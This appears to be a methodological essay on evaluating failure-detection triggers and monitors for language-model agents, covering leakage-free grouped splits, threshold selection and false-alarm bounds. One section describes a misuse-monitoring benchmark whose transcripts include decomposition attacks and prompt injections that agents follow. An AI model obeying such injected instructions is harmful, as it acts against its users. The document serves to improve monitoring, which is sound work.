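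Leakage doesn't account for the whole drop of 28 points. A bug also lowered the 56.5% score by cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and each counted as a mistake. The probe reached 61.5% after the bug was fixed and the hidden states were taken from the same point in the model as in the first version. The remaining 23 points still aren't a clean measurement of the leak, because the first version used only 1,000 examples and the later one used 32,000 training pairs.

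In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared grouped and random splits for detectors of hallucinations, the false answers that a model gives as fact. Their questions asked a model to choose between two scientists, and several questions concerned the same person. On questions where the model demonstrably knew the relevant facts, a probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.730 when they kept each person's questions on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when they split the questions at random. A table in the paper gives the grouped figure as 0.765, which would make the gap 14 points instead of 17. The grouped figure also comes from five-fold cross-validation and the random-split figure from single splits, so grouping isn't the only difference between them.

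The leak raised some detectors' scores more than others'. Tong and colleagues' own method removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers shifts. Its score was less than one point higher under the random split than under the grouped split. Under the random split, the probe scores 0.90 and the keyword method 0.92, but under the grouped split the keyword method scores much higher than the probe. A developer who saw only the random-split results would have little reason to choose the method that works on new people. After training on scientists alone, the probe scored 0.753 on one set of questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, and 0.677 on another. Its grouped-split score was much closer to these results than its random-split score of 0.904, though the new questions differed in more than their subjects.

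Leakage can also push a result below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tests a probe that classifies whether a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. Every example had two versions, one with a conflict and one without. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the test row was nearly a copy of a training row with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with the random split and 56% when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split.

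The first version of the preference paper had the same problem in another probe, which judged each reply separately. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, and the probe's accuracy was 21.75%. That version cited the low accuracy as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. When the data was split by pair, accuracy was 54.9%, and Kirin withdrew this evidence.

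A leak can raise or lower a result, depending on the siblings' labels. Attempts at the same question tend to end the same way, so a leak usually makes a trigger look better than it is. But if a developer makes test data by inserting an error into a copy of each successful attempt, the siblings have opposite labels, and the leak may hide a real signal. An accuracy well below 50% on a balanced two-way task is therefore a reason to check the split.

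### When grouping changes little

Some results barely change when the data is split differently. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a probe predicted from a model's hidden states whether an attempt at a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. The data held 144,000 attempts at 35,854 problems for each of two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly every problem had four attempts. Subhnil and colleagues split the data by problem and, for comparison, also split the attempts at random, with 70% in training. In the random split, the share of validation attempts whose problem also appeared in training was 97.6%, close to the 97.3% given by the formula above.

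They also measured how often the probe missed two kinds of failure, where a miss means rating a wrong attempt as more likely right than wrong. In one kind, a single step made a correct answer practically unreachable. In the other, a correct answer stayed within reach throughout. The table gives the difference between the two miss rates after controlling for length, difficulty and two other variables.

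| Result | Model | Split by problem | Split by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for a correct final answer | 4B | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| AUROC for a correct final answer | 8B | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Difference in miss rates | 4B | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| Difference in miss rates | 8B | 0.125 | 0.119 |

For the smaller model, the two AUROCs agree to within 0.003 despite almost complete overlap between the problems. The probe probably relied mainly on properties that carry over to new problems. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, reached 0.78 on new problems. Memorising single problems may also have been hard, because there were so many of them and nearly every attempt had at most three siblings.

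But the same leak more than doubled the smaller model's difference in miss rates. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a difference as an effect only if it exceeded 0.08, so the leaky split would have turned a negative finding into a positive one. This problem didn't show up in the AUROC, so close agreement on that measure for one classifier doesn't make the random split safe for other results from the same data.

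Agreement also depends on which unit the developer grouped by. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained a probe to detect whether someone had replaced an earlier result in a chain of arithmetic with a wrong one. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all the models they tested, and they report that the probe still worked when they held out whole problems. This is expected, because every problem appears both with and without an error, so recognising the problem doesn't help predict the label.

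All 500 of Goel and colleagues' problems come from 12 template functions, which fill fixed wordings with different numbers. Each template produces about 42 problems on average, so splitting the folds by problem will put the same templates on both sides, although the paper says that no template is on both. Their result is good evidence that the probe didn't memorise problems. To find out whether the probe depends on the wordings, they would have to train on eleven templates and test on the twelfth.

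### Making a grouped split

The developer first identifies the unit that will be new when the trigger is in use. If the trigger has to work on new questions, the unit is the question. If the questions are made from templates and the trigger must also work on new kinds of question, the unit is the template. For a medical system, the unit is usually the patient, or the hospital if the developers want to sell the system to other hospitals. For a coding agent it may be the repository, and for a browser agent, the website.

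The developer then assigns whole units to training, development and test data before computing anything else. In the running example, the developer shuffles the 500 question identifiers and divides them among the three sets. All attempts and steps go into the same set as their question. The assignment is worth storing so that later attempts at an old question go into the set that question already belongs to.

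The developer splits the data before fitting anything, and then fits only on the training questions. This applies to preprocessing as well as to the classifier's weights. Tong and colleagues standardise their features and compress the hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and they refit both steps in each training fold. Subhnil and colleagues convert one set of features to zeros and ones, using each feature's 90th percentile in the training folds as its cut-off.

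Finally, the developer counts the units that appear in more than one set:

C = |Q_train ∩ Q_dev| + |Q_train ∩ Q_test| + |Q_dev ∩ Q_test|.

Kirin requires this count to be zero. The developer should take the identifiers from the files the classifier receives, since a later merge or resampling step can undo a correct assignment.

The same question in different words may have two identifiers, so identifiers don't catch every duplicate. Subhnil and colleagues compared their problems with those in several public benchmarks and found no matches after standardizing spacing and capitalization, but they point out that this check can't find paraphrases. To look for paraphrases, a developer can search for the training question most similar to each test question and read the closest pairs.

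The count also has to include every dataset used to fit any part of the trigger. Subhnil and colleagues had a reference set of 818 attempts in which a known step had ruined the answer, and 815 of these were also in the larger collection they trained on. They removed every problem in the reference set from one probe's training data, and for another probe they added an evaluation on only the problems it hadn't been trained on.

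### When several units apply

Steps belong to attempts, attempts belong to questions, and questions may belong to templates. The developer groups the data by the largest of these units that will be new when the trigger is in use, which also keeps the smaller units within it together. Suppose the 500 questions came from 50 templates with ten questions each. A split by template could put 25 templates in training, 10 in development and 15 in the test set, which gives the same 250, 100 and 150 questions as before. The test set then has 15 independent units instead of 150, and the confidence intervals have to reflect that.

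Splitting by a larger unit isn't always better. If a company will use a trigger only in the twenty repositories it already has, the split should be by task, with the latest tasks in the test set, because in use the trigger will have data from older tasks in the same repositories. Holding out whole repositories would test a situation that won't arise, and the result would probably be too pessimistic. If the company later offers the trigger to customers, it will need a new evaluation split by repository.

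Units can also cross, as when a coding agent works for many users in many repositories and each user is active in several of them. To test on new users and new repositories together, the developer can hold out 30% of each. If tasks are spread evenly, 49% of them have a training user and a training repository, and 9% have a test user and a test repository. The developer has to leave out the other 42%, which are mixed. If this discards too much data, the developer can run two separate evaluations, one split by user and one by repository. These show whether new users or new repositories lower performance more, but they don't measure the effect of both at once.

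If one question compares people A and B and another compares B and C, all three have to stay on the same side of the split. Chains of such questions can join most of the dataset into one group, and then the developer has to drop some of those questions.

A classifier can learn what makes questions hard in general, whichever unit is used to split the data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes all its splits by question. On logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On 1,164 further questions, that confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. A trigger may legitimately use difficulty, but a question's difficulty is the same at step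 1 and step 30, so it can't show when to intervene. Kirin also compared attempts at the same question, which removes difficulty from the result.

### Small datasets

With 100 questions instead of 500, a single split would leave only 30 for testing, and the result would depend heavily on which 30 they were. Grouped cross-validation uses every question for testing. The developer divides the questions into five folds of 20, trains on four folds, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. Each of the 800 attempts then has a score from a classifier trained without its question. If failures are concentrated in a few questions, the developer should balance the folds so that each has a similar share of the failures. Tong and colleagues use a method that does this while keeping each person's questions together.

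Cross-validation gives an optimistic score if the developer also uses it to choose settings, such as the layer of the model or the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small), and then reports the best setting's score. Nested cross-validation separates choosing the settings from scoring the result. For each outer test fold of 20 questions, the developer divides the other 80 into four inner folds, also by question, and compares the settings on these. The developer then fits a classifier with the best setting to all 80 questions and scores it once on the outer fold. With ten settings, each outer fold takes 40 inner fits and one final fit, for a total of 205 fits across the five outer folds. This takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a large network.

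The inner folds need grouping as much as the outer ones. If attempts at one question are on both sides of an inner split, the comparison favours settings that memorise questions. The outer score will still be valid, but the setting it measures will be badly chosen. Yen concludes from the 24.4% result that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer. Where there is enough data for a separate test set, one level of grouped cross-validation on the remaining questions is sufficient. Kirin chose the settings for the logic-puzzle probe this way.

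How the questions are divided into folds can decide a close result. Subhnil and colleagues ran a five-fold comparison on 1,722 questions six times, with different folds each time. Their classifier's lead in AUROC over the best method without hidden states ranged from 0.036 to 0.056, and it reached the required 0.05 in three of the six runs. They judged the result by the average lead, 0.049, and recorded a failure. Repeating the comparison with new folds reduces the effect of any one division, but it adds no new questions, so the uncertainty from having few questions remains.

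Cross-validation also produces five classifiers, while a deployed trigger uses only one. Developers usually fit that one to all the data afterwards, as Goel and colleagues did with their probe before testing interventions. The cross-validated score then estimates the performance of the procedure that produced the trigger. Any later test of the trigger itself, including a live one, needs questions that were not in any fold.

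## Choosing the threshold on training and development data

To use a score for triggering interventions, the developer must choose the threshold at which the trigger fires. The data used to choose the threshold can't later provide a fair test of it, so the running example has three sets of questions instead of two.

### The order of work

The developer fits the score on the 250 training questions, then applies it to the 800 attempts at the 100 development questions, which were not used to fit it. The developer uses these 800 attempts to choose the threshold and every other setting that affects when the trigger fires: the number of early steps in which it cannot fire, the cooldown (how many steps it must wait after an intervention) and the call budget (the maximum number of interventions in one attempt). The developer then freezes these settings, along with the score's weights and preprocessing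 constants, and saves them with a date. Only then does the developer open the 150 test questions, run the trigger once and report the result.

The settings should be chosen together because they interact. In Trivedi and colleagues' collaborative decoding system, the threshold, the waiting window, the number of calls and the length of each corrective passage all affect how much the larger model contributes. Changing any one of them after fixing the others produces a different trigger.

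A threshold set on the training questions instead of the development set can be too low, because a fitted score usually separates successful attempts from failed ones better on the data it was fitted to than on new data. Suppose 5% of the successful training attempts ever reach a score of 0.62, while 5% of the successful development attempts ever reach 0.70. A threshold of 0.62 would then interrupt more than 5% of successful attempts at new questions. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for deciding when an agent's run has gone wrong, avoids this problem by randomly splitting its calibration data in two, using one part to build the score and the other to set the threshold.

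### What the threshold is for

A developer can choose the threshold based on a target false-alarm rate, an intervention budget or net benefit, and these criteria usually lead to different thresholds.

A target false-alarm rate limits how many good attempts the trigger interrupts, meaning attempts that would have ended correctly without help. If 30% of the 800 development attempts fail, 560 are good, and a 10% limit allows alarms in up to 56 of them. This kind of target suits cases where interruptions do damage or annoy users.

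An intervention budget limits how many attempts get an intervention, for example because reviewers have time for only a quarter of them. The developer sets the threshold at the value that 200 of the 800 development attempts reach, which requires no labels. Taking this value from the test attempts would use the test set to choose the threshold, even without labels. The threshold keeps the intervention rate at a quarter only while the mix of attempts stays the same. A trigger with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate intervenes in 25% of attempts when 30% of them fail, but in 35% when half of them fail.

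Net benefit counts what the interventions gain and subtracts what they cost. The figures in *DreamAvoid* (2026) are a good illustration. Its trigger watches a robot for the critical phase just before contact with an object, so that the system can intervene in time. On 80 held-out videos, each with one critical phase, three thresholds gave these results:

| Threshold | Interventions | Correctly timed | Phases missed |
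|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 76 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 93 | 79 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds ten interventions and catches six more phases. Lowering it further to 0.3 adds another eleven interventions but catches only three more phases. Whether those three justify the extra interventions depends on how often an intervention rescues a run and how often it spoils one, which only a live evaluation can measure. The table also can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate per good run, because every video has a phase to catch. A language model produced the reference timings, so "correctly timed" means in agreement with that model.

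Many papers choose the threshold that maximises F1. However, F1 depends on how common failures are in the data, and failures are often far more common in test collections than in real use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reject F1 for this reason and maximise detection subject to a limit on false alarms.

### False alarms per step and per attempt

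A false-alarm rate needs a unit, and the choice of unit makes a great difference. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that the score reaches it at 1% of the steps in good attempts. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in an attempt of T steps would be

1 − (1 − p)^T,

which for p = 0.01 and T = 40 is 33%. A trigger that sounds nearly silent would interrupt one good attempt in three. To keep the rate at 5% per attempt, the developer would need

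p = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/40) ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% per step.

Steps in the same attempt aren't independent, though. If high scores last for whole attempts, the 1% of steps with alarms could all fall in 1% of attempts. If no good attempt has more than one alarm, the alarms are spread over 40% of attempts. A per-step rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a per-attempt rate anywhere from 1% to 40%, and converting one to the other requires knowing how scores within an attempt are correlated.

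The developer can avoid the conversion by working with whole attempts from the start. As in counting detections, only an attempt's highest score matters. Let M_i be that score for attempt i, taken over the steps where the trigger may fire. Then, for good attempts,

false-alarm rate = share of good attempts with M_i ≥ θ.

The threshold for a 5% rate is therefore the 95% quantile of the good attempts' maxima. In the running example, the developer lists the 560 maxima from highest to lowest and takes the 28th. If it is 0.74 and the 29th is 0.73, a threshold of 0.74 raises an alarm in 28 good development attempts, or 5%. The developer doesn't have to handle the correlation between steps separately because each M_i already reflects it. *E-valuator* also uses the maximum of each successful attempt and defines a false alarm as rejecting a successful attempt at any point.

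Steps inside the initial no-fire period don't count towards the maximum. The cooldown and the call budget don't affect whether a first alarm occurs, but they limit how many interventions a good attempt can receive after it. If attempts in use run to 80 steps, the score has twice as many chances to cross 0.74, and the 5% rate will no longer hold.

Some triggers need a threshold that changes with position, because scores drift upwards as attempts go on. Choosing 40 separate thresholds on 100 questions would risk overfitting. It is simpler to compute the average score c_t of good training attempts at each step t and fire when s(H_t) − c_t reaches a single threshold. The developer sets this threshold to the quantile of the maximum of s(H_t) − c_t, and so still chooses only one number on the development data.

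The frozen threshold is set to give a 5% rate on the development attempts, but the rate on new questions will differ somewhat. Methods with a statistical guarantee, such as *E-valuator* and the sequential tests that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, use a more cautious threshold to allow for this difference.

### How choosing on the test set inflates a result

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on the test questions, none of which has any real effect, and reports the one with the largest measured gain. Each measured gain has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 gains will average 1.87 standard errors, or about 3.7 points. There is also a 40% chance that at least one gain will exceed 1.96 standard errors and look statistically significant.

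Twenty neighbouring thresholds inflate the result less than twenty unrelated ideas, because they fire in mostly the same attempts. If every pair of measured gains has correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all settings share and a part of its own. Choosing the best exploits only the second part, and the expected inflation for k settings is

σ √(1 − ρ) · e_k,

where σ is the standard error and e_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws.

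| Settings tried | Inflation in points, independent | Inflation in points, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The development result is inflated in the same way, which is harmless as long as nobody reports it as the trigger's performance. Trying 50 settings on the development set may lead to a poor choice, but the test result for the chosen setting will still be unbiased.

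Pramod and colleagues measured how much this matters for monitors that watch AI agents for misuse. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests (a decomposition attack). In others, a tool's output contains a malicious instruction that the agent follows (a prompt injection). The monitors are language models that read each transcript as it grows and rate how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags at any point. Timing credit is the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the harmful goal.

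For each measure, the paper's main figures use the threshold that performed best on the evaluation transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the benign ones. To measure how much this inflated the results, Pramod and colleagues redrew the split of benign transcripts 500 times. Each time, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the transcripts' maximum scores in a tenth of the benign data and evaluated it on the rest. The table gives the average gain from choosing the threshold on the evaluation data, for two monitor models.

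| Measure | Attack | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | decomposition | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Timing credit | decomposition | 0.124 | 0.118 |
| Timing credit | injection | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Recall can be inflated only slightly because it never falls as the threshold is lowered. The best threshold for recall is therefore the lowest one that meets the false-alarm limit, which both procedures are meant to find. Timing credit can rise or fall, since a lower threshold may turn a well-timed flag into a premature one. A search over the evaluation data can then find a higher threshold that improves timing but loses some recall. In the injection transcripts, this search gains little because the period that earns credit is usually only two messages long and the best monitors nearly always flag within it.

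Pramod and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference between the two rules, not to overfitting. Their calibration data had no harmful transcripts, so no threshold drawn from them could have aimed at good timing. The 0.12 therefore mixes the effect of looking at the test data with the effect of aiming at something else, and a development set with harmful transcripts might legitimately recover part of it. As a warning to readers the figure still holds, because a deployed monitor with the quantile threshold would have the lower timing credit. The choice of procedure even changed the order of the monitors. These are the timing credits of four Gemma monitors on decomposition attacks:

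| What the monitor rates | Threshold chosen on evaluation data | Threshold chosen on calibration splits |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations extracted from the transcript | 0.495 | 0.359 |
| The latest action, given the whole transcript | 0.433 | 0.260 |
| The latest action, given only that message | 0.334 | 0.327 |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.166 | 0.035 |

A developer who chose the threshold on the evaluation data would conclude that context helps a monitor judge the latest action in time, but the monitor without context does better when the threshold is chosen on the calibration splits.

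### Small development sets and coarse scores

For decomposition attacks, a tenth of the benign data is 58 transcripts, so only about six of them lie above the 90% quantile. Even if the transcripts are independent, a 10% rate measured on 58 cases has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 58), or 3.9 percentage points. In the one split for which Pramod and colleagues report details, thresholds meant to flag 10% of benign transcripts flagged between 1.3% and 13% of the remaining ones, depending on the monitor. The monitor that flagged 1.3% caught 54% of harmful transcripts, compared with 86% when its threshold was chosen on the evaluation data.

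Coarse scores make the problem worse because they leave few thresholds to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole number from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign transcripts, which was over the limit. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged no benign transcripts and caught 55% of the decomposition attacks. For the locally run models, each message's score was the average of five ratings, which allows more possible values. Before freezing anything, a developer should count the distinct values the score takes on the development data. This check doesn't require labels, and it would have exposed a faulty configuration of Qwen3.6 in which the model reached its output limit before giving a rating and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

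Hand-labelled development sets are often smaller still. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring the reliability of agents on long tasks, uses two thresholds to detect a "meltdown" in an agent's tool calls. It proposes testing 12 pairs of thresholds on 50 hand-labelled pilot episodes and choosing the pair with the highest F1. If ten of the 50 episodes were meltdowns, one detection more or less would change recall by ten percentage points, so chance could easily decide which pair is chosen. The paper leaves the full labelling to future work. The thresholds it uses come from 1,590 shorter episodes, and it does not yet report their precision or recall.

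A developer can see how unstable a threshold is by drawing 100 development questions at random with replacement, recomputing the threshold, and repeating this about a thousand times. The draw has to be by question because the 560 good attempts are far from independent. If the 95% quantile ranges from 0.66 to 0.81, a third decimal place in the threshold is meaningless, and the true false-alarm rate may be far from the target. Pramod and colleagues chose a new threshold in each of 2,000 resamples so that their confidence intervals would include the uncertainty from choosing it. For one monitor, no threshold met the false-alarm limit in 12% of the resamples, and the interval for its recall extended down to zero.

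### What a strict false-alarm limit costs

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes an intervention trigger for a medical language model. After every token, a probe on the model's hidden states estimates whether the answer is heading towards a harmful recommendation. When the trigger fires, the system steers the next stretch of text away from risky wording and then lets the model continue normally. The firing rule combines four signals and five thresholds. The team used development data to fix these thresholds and the conditions for ending an intervention, and did not reselect any of them on the test set. It counts false alarms per answer, so an answer that needs no intervention counts as one false alarm if the trigger fires anywhere in it.

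For a test of how well the trigger ranks answers, the team set thresholds on the development data for three limits on false alarms:

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Risky answers caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.70% | 92.34% |
| 5% | 32.44% | 93.93% |
| 1% | 11.98% | 96.77% |

At the strictest limit, the trigger misses 88% of risky answers, although its AUC of 0.853 is fairly good. A hospital that needs a 1% limit would not have seen this problem from the AUC or the last column.

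The technical report doesn't print the false-alarm rates that these thresholds produced on the test data, but a reader can partly recover them. If the test set has r risky answers for every harmless one, the definition of precision gives

false-alarm rate = r × recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

The three rates are then in the ratio 10.7 : 5.2 : 1, close to the intended 10 : 5 : 1. Either the thresholds transferred well or all three rates missed their targets by the same factor. If the rates were on target, about 70% of the test answers were risky, which explains the high precision. In a service where 5% of answers are risky, the threshold for the 10% limit would give a precision of about 21%, so about four in five alarms would be false.

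Some detections may also come too late to prevent the error. In risky answers where a reader could identify the point at which the error became certain, 55% of first activations came at or before that point. With the same frozen settings, the trigger intervened in 4.69% of examples in a health benchmark and in none in five other benchmarks covering mathematics, writing and general instructions. Using the same settings throughout gives better evidence than choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark, because a service has to run with one setting for all its users.

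### Thresholds from training data alone

A developer with few labels can sometimes do without a development set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, built a trigger for agents that search the web, using the entropy of each step, which measures how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. They sampled 170 training questions from one benchmark, had a language model mark which steps were wrong, and fitted a logistic regression

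P(step is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wH + b))),

where H is the step's entropy. The threshold is the entropy at which this probability is one half, −b/w. They repeated the fit on 1,000 resamples of the steps and took the range that contained 95% of the thresholds. Below this range the agent gets no advice, above it the agent always does, and in between the chance of advice rises in proportion to the entropy. After each piece of advice, the trigger stays silent for one step.

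Using training data is defensible here because the regression fits only two numbers, which leaves little to overfit. But a probability of one half corresponds to no particular false-alarm rate or budget, and the threshold it gives depends on how many wrong steps the training data contain. The resampling treats steps as independent, which makes the range too narrow. A developer who changes the model also has to fit the thresholds again. For ordinary steps, the range was 0.314 to 0.413 with an 8-billion-parameter agent and 0.877 to 1.384 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

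The frozen thresholds also worked on other benchmarks, but the trigger fired at different rates. The smaller agent's accuracy rose from 29.1% to 36.9% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and from 25.6% to 37.2% on xbench, another search benchmark. The trigger fired at 32% of its checks on GAIA and 58% on xbench. Zhang and colleagues interpret the higher rate as the trigger adapting to harder questions. They may well be right, but an operator who had budgeted for the GAIA rate would have paid for almost twice as many calls per check on xbench.

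Zhang and colleagues afterwards tried 21 combinations of threshold and cooldown on GAIA, and the best reached 43.0% accuracy with about two interventions per question. They rightly kept 36.9% as their headline figure, because the 43.0% comes from a search over the test questions. Part of the six-point difference is probably real, since accuracy rose fairly steadily as the thresholds came down before it levelled off, and part is the kind of luck calculated above. Measuring how much of the difference is real would require new questions.

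### Leaving the threshold untuned

Another way to avoid overfitting is not to tune at all. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, replayed five recorded runs of a coding agent, each 28 to 59 actions long, through a model of human emotions that builds up "frustration" when things go wrong. Modgil left every threshold at its initial theoretical value, arguing that tuning would overfit a small set of labels. The three triggers that used the emotional state fired on 39% to 83% of all actions. Frustration passed its threshold of 0.7 between actions 12 and 21 in every run and never came down again.

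Modgil calls this failure structural rather than a result of the parameter setting, and the data support that. Frustration reached its maximum of 1.0 in all five runs, including one that ended in a correct solution, so any threshold on it would fire in every run. Tuning could only change when the first alarm came. A long cooldown would reduce the number of interruptions, but the trigger would still interrupt every run.

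Modgil originally wrote that agents build up frustration faster than it fades, but an erratum in the second version corrects this explanation. The software never made frustration fade during the replays, and none of the rules for interpreting the agent's behaviour could lower it. The firing rates are still correct, but they describe a score that could only go up, so they give no evidence about how agents behave. A developer can detect such a score without labels by plotting it over a few development attempts. Modgil suggests triggers that respond to how fast the state is changing.

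There is good reason to worry about labels that mark when to intervene. Three annotators marked where someone should have intervened in a run of 56 actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. A threshold tuned to one annotator's labels would mostly fit that annotator. This is a good reason to choose the threshold by the false-alarm rate, which can be calculated from the outcome of each attempt without anyone judging the right moment to intervene.

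### Refitting after the choice

After choosing the threshold on the 100 development questions, the safest course is for the developer to leave the score unchanged. Refitting it on all 350 questions would probably improve it, but would also change its scale. If the refitted score were slightly higher for good attempts, the old threshold of 0.74 might raise alarms in 8% of them instead of 5%, and the developer would have no unused development questions left to detect the change.

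If data are too scarce for that, cross-validation can supply the threshold. With five folds grouped by question and a 30% failure rate, the 350 questions yield 1,960 good attempts, each scored by a classifier that was not trained on its question. Setting the threshold at the 98th highest of these attempts' maximum scores flags 5% of them. The developer then fits the final classifier on all 350 questions and keeps that threshold. The result is approximate because the five classifiers and the final one differ a little, so it is worth first comparing the thresholds that each fold would give separately. If these vary widely, the pooled threshold won't transfer to the final classifier.

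*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) chose a threshold for a monitor that predicts how often a model in training will give misaligned answers. The calibration data came from training runs with three random seeds. The predictor was fitted on two seeds and used to predict the third, and the predictions were pooled. The paper then compared thresholds by F0.5, a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall. A threshold of 5% misaligned answers scored 93.6% and one of 6% scored 93.4%, but the paper adopted 6% because it missed fewer dangerous cases. These scores are less directly comparable than they appear, because the threshold also defines which models count as dangerous, so changing it changes both when the monitor raises an alarm and which models it should flag.

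### Looking at the test set more than once

When a test shows that the trigger fires too late, the developer may be tempted to lower the threshold and run the test again. The second run no longer tests a frozen trigger. After 20 such rounds, the inflation can approach the 3.7 points calculated above, even if the rounds are months apart and each change seemed sensible at the time. Rounds also add up across a team, because a colleague who designs the next version around last month's test result has used the test questions too.

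The developer should report the first result, treat the 150 questions as development data from then on, and collect new questions for the next version. If the fault is a plain bug, such as reading a score from the wrong column, the developer can fix it and rerun the test, but should publish both results and say what changed.

Varying the threshold after the test is legitimate as long as the main result remains the one at the original threshold. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) does this well. It applied the same rule to the same stored predictions at its reference threshold of 0.950 and at 0.900, 0.925 and 0.975, without refitting anything. Before interpreting the results at the other thresholds, it confirmed that the rerun reproduced all 44,901 stored decisions at 0.950. A finding passed only if it held at 0.950 and at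 least two of the other three thresholds, so a better result at 0.925 could not replace the main one.

When some test questions have influenced a choice, the developer can recompute the result on those that haven't. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) used a probe to guide a reasoning model's choice among candidate tokens, and selected the probe's configuration by its AUC on part of the evaluation problems. On the 61 problems not used to compute that AUC, guided generation beat ordinary sampling at all four intervention budgets, by 2.16 to 5.71 points, so the choice of configuration alone is unlikely to have produced the gains. But the 61 problems weren't a random sample. They didn't count toward the AUC because no pair of candidates in them differed enough in estimated value, so the gain on them may not match the gain on new problems in general.

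## Bounding the error rate of a frozen threshold, and updating it after deployment

The number of independent good samples the developer had mainly determines how far the false-alarm rate on new questions can differ from the rate on the development set. First, suppose the developer had 100 such samples, with one attempt each, and recorded each attempt's maximum score.

### A rate that holds on average

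Conformal methods set a threshold by rank. Put the maximum score of one new good attempt among the 100 from development. If nothing distinguishes the new attempt from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. With n development samples and no ties, the chance that it lies above the k-th smallest development value is

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

To keep this chance at or below an allowed rate α, the developer chooses

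k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 100 and α = 5%, the product is 95.95, so k is 96 and the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or 4.95%. The trigger must fire only above the 96th value. Since the rule in the running example fires at or above θ, the developer sets θ just above that value. With fewer than 19 good samples, k is larger than n and no threshold qualifies.

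The 4.95% is an average over all the development sets the developer might have drawn. For independent samples without ties, the true false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k, here 5 and 96. Its standard deviation is

√(5 × 96 / (101² × 102)) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. In 90% of development sets the true rate lies between 2.0% and 8.9%, and in 44% of them it is above 5%. The developer has only one set and can't tell which kind it is. With 1,000 good samples, the standard deviation would fall to 0.7 points.

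### A bound that holds with high confidence

A hospital or a bank may want a statement about the threshold it is actually going to use. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent good samples is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 59 this is 4.8%, so 59 good samples without an alarm support the claim "under 5%" with 95% confidence. To claim "under 1%", the developer needs 299. Each false alarm in the sample raises the number required:

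| False alarms seen | Good samples needed for "under 10%" | "under 5%" | "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 89 | 181 | 913 |

These numbers apply to a threshold fixed beforehand, and also to one taken from the same samples by rank, if the rank depends only on the number of samples and the limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this rule to test monitors that read a language model's internal activations. With 100 good samples and a 5% limit, the rule chooses the second-largest maximum, which leaves one sample above the threshold. The conformal threshold is the fifth-largest, and the same calculation bounds its error rate only at 8.9%. The extra confidence from using the second-largest maximum reduces detections, because its true error rate averages 2% when the limit allows 5%.

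With too few samples, there is no usable threshold. One of Gao's tests, on a web application agent, had only 23 good samples, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a success, because a monitor that is switched off also has no false alarms.

### Why eight attempts are not eight samples

The 560 good development attempts in the running example come from at most 100 questions. If none of them raised an alarm and they were all independent, they would support a bound of 0.6% on the false-alarm rate. But if all attempts at a question behave alike, they are worth no more than 100 independent samples, which support a bound of only 3%. The correct bound is usually somewhere in between, and it depends on how correlated attempts at the same question are, which the developer doesn't know.

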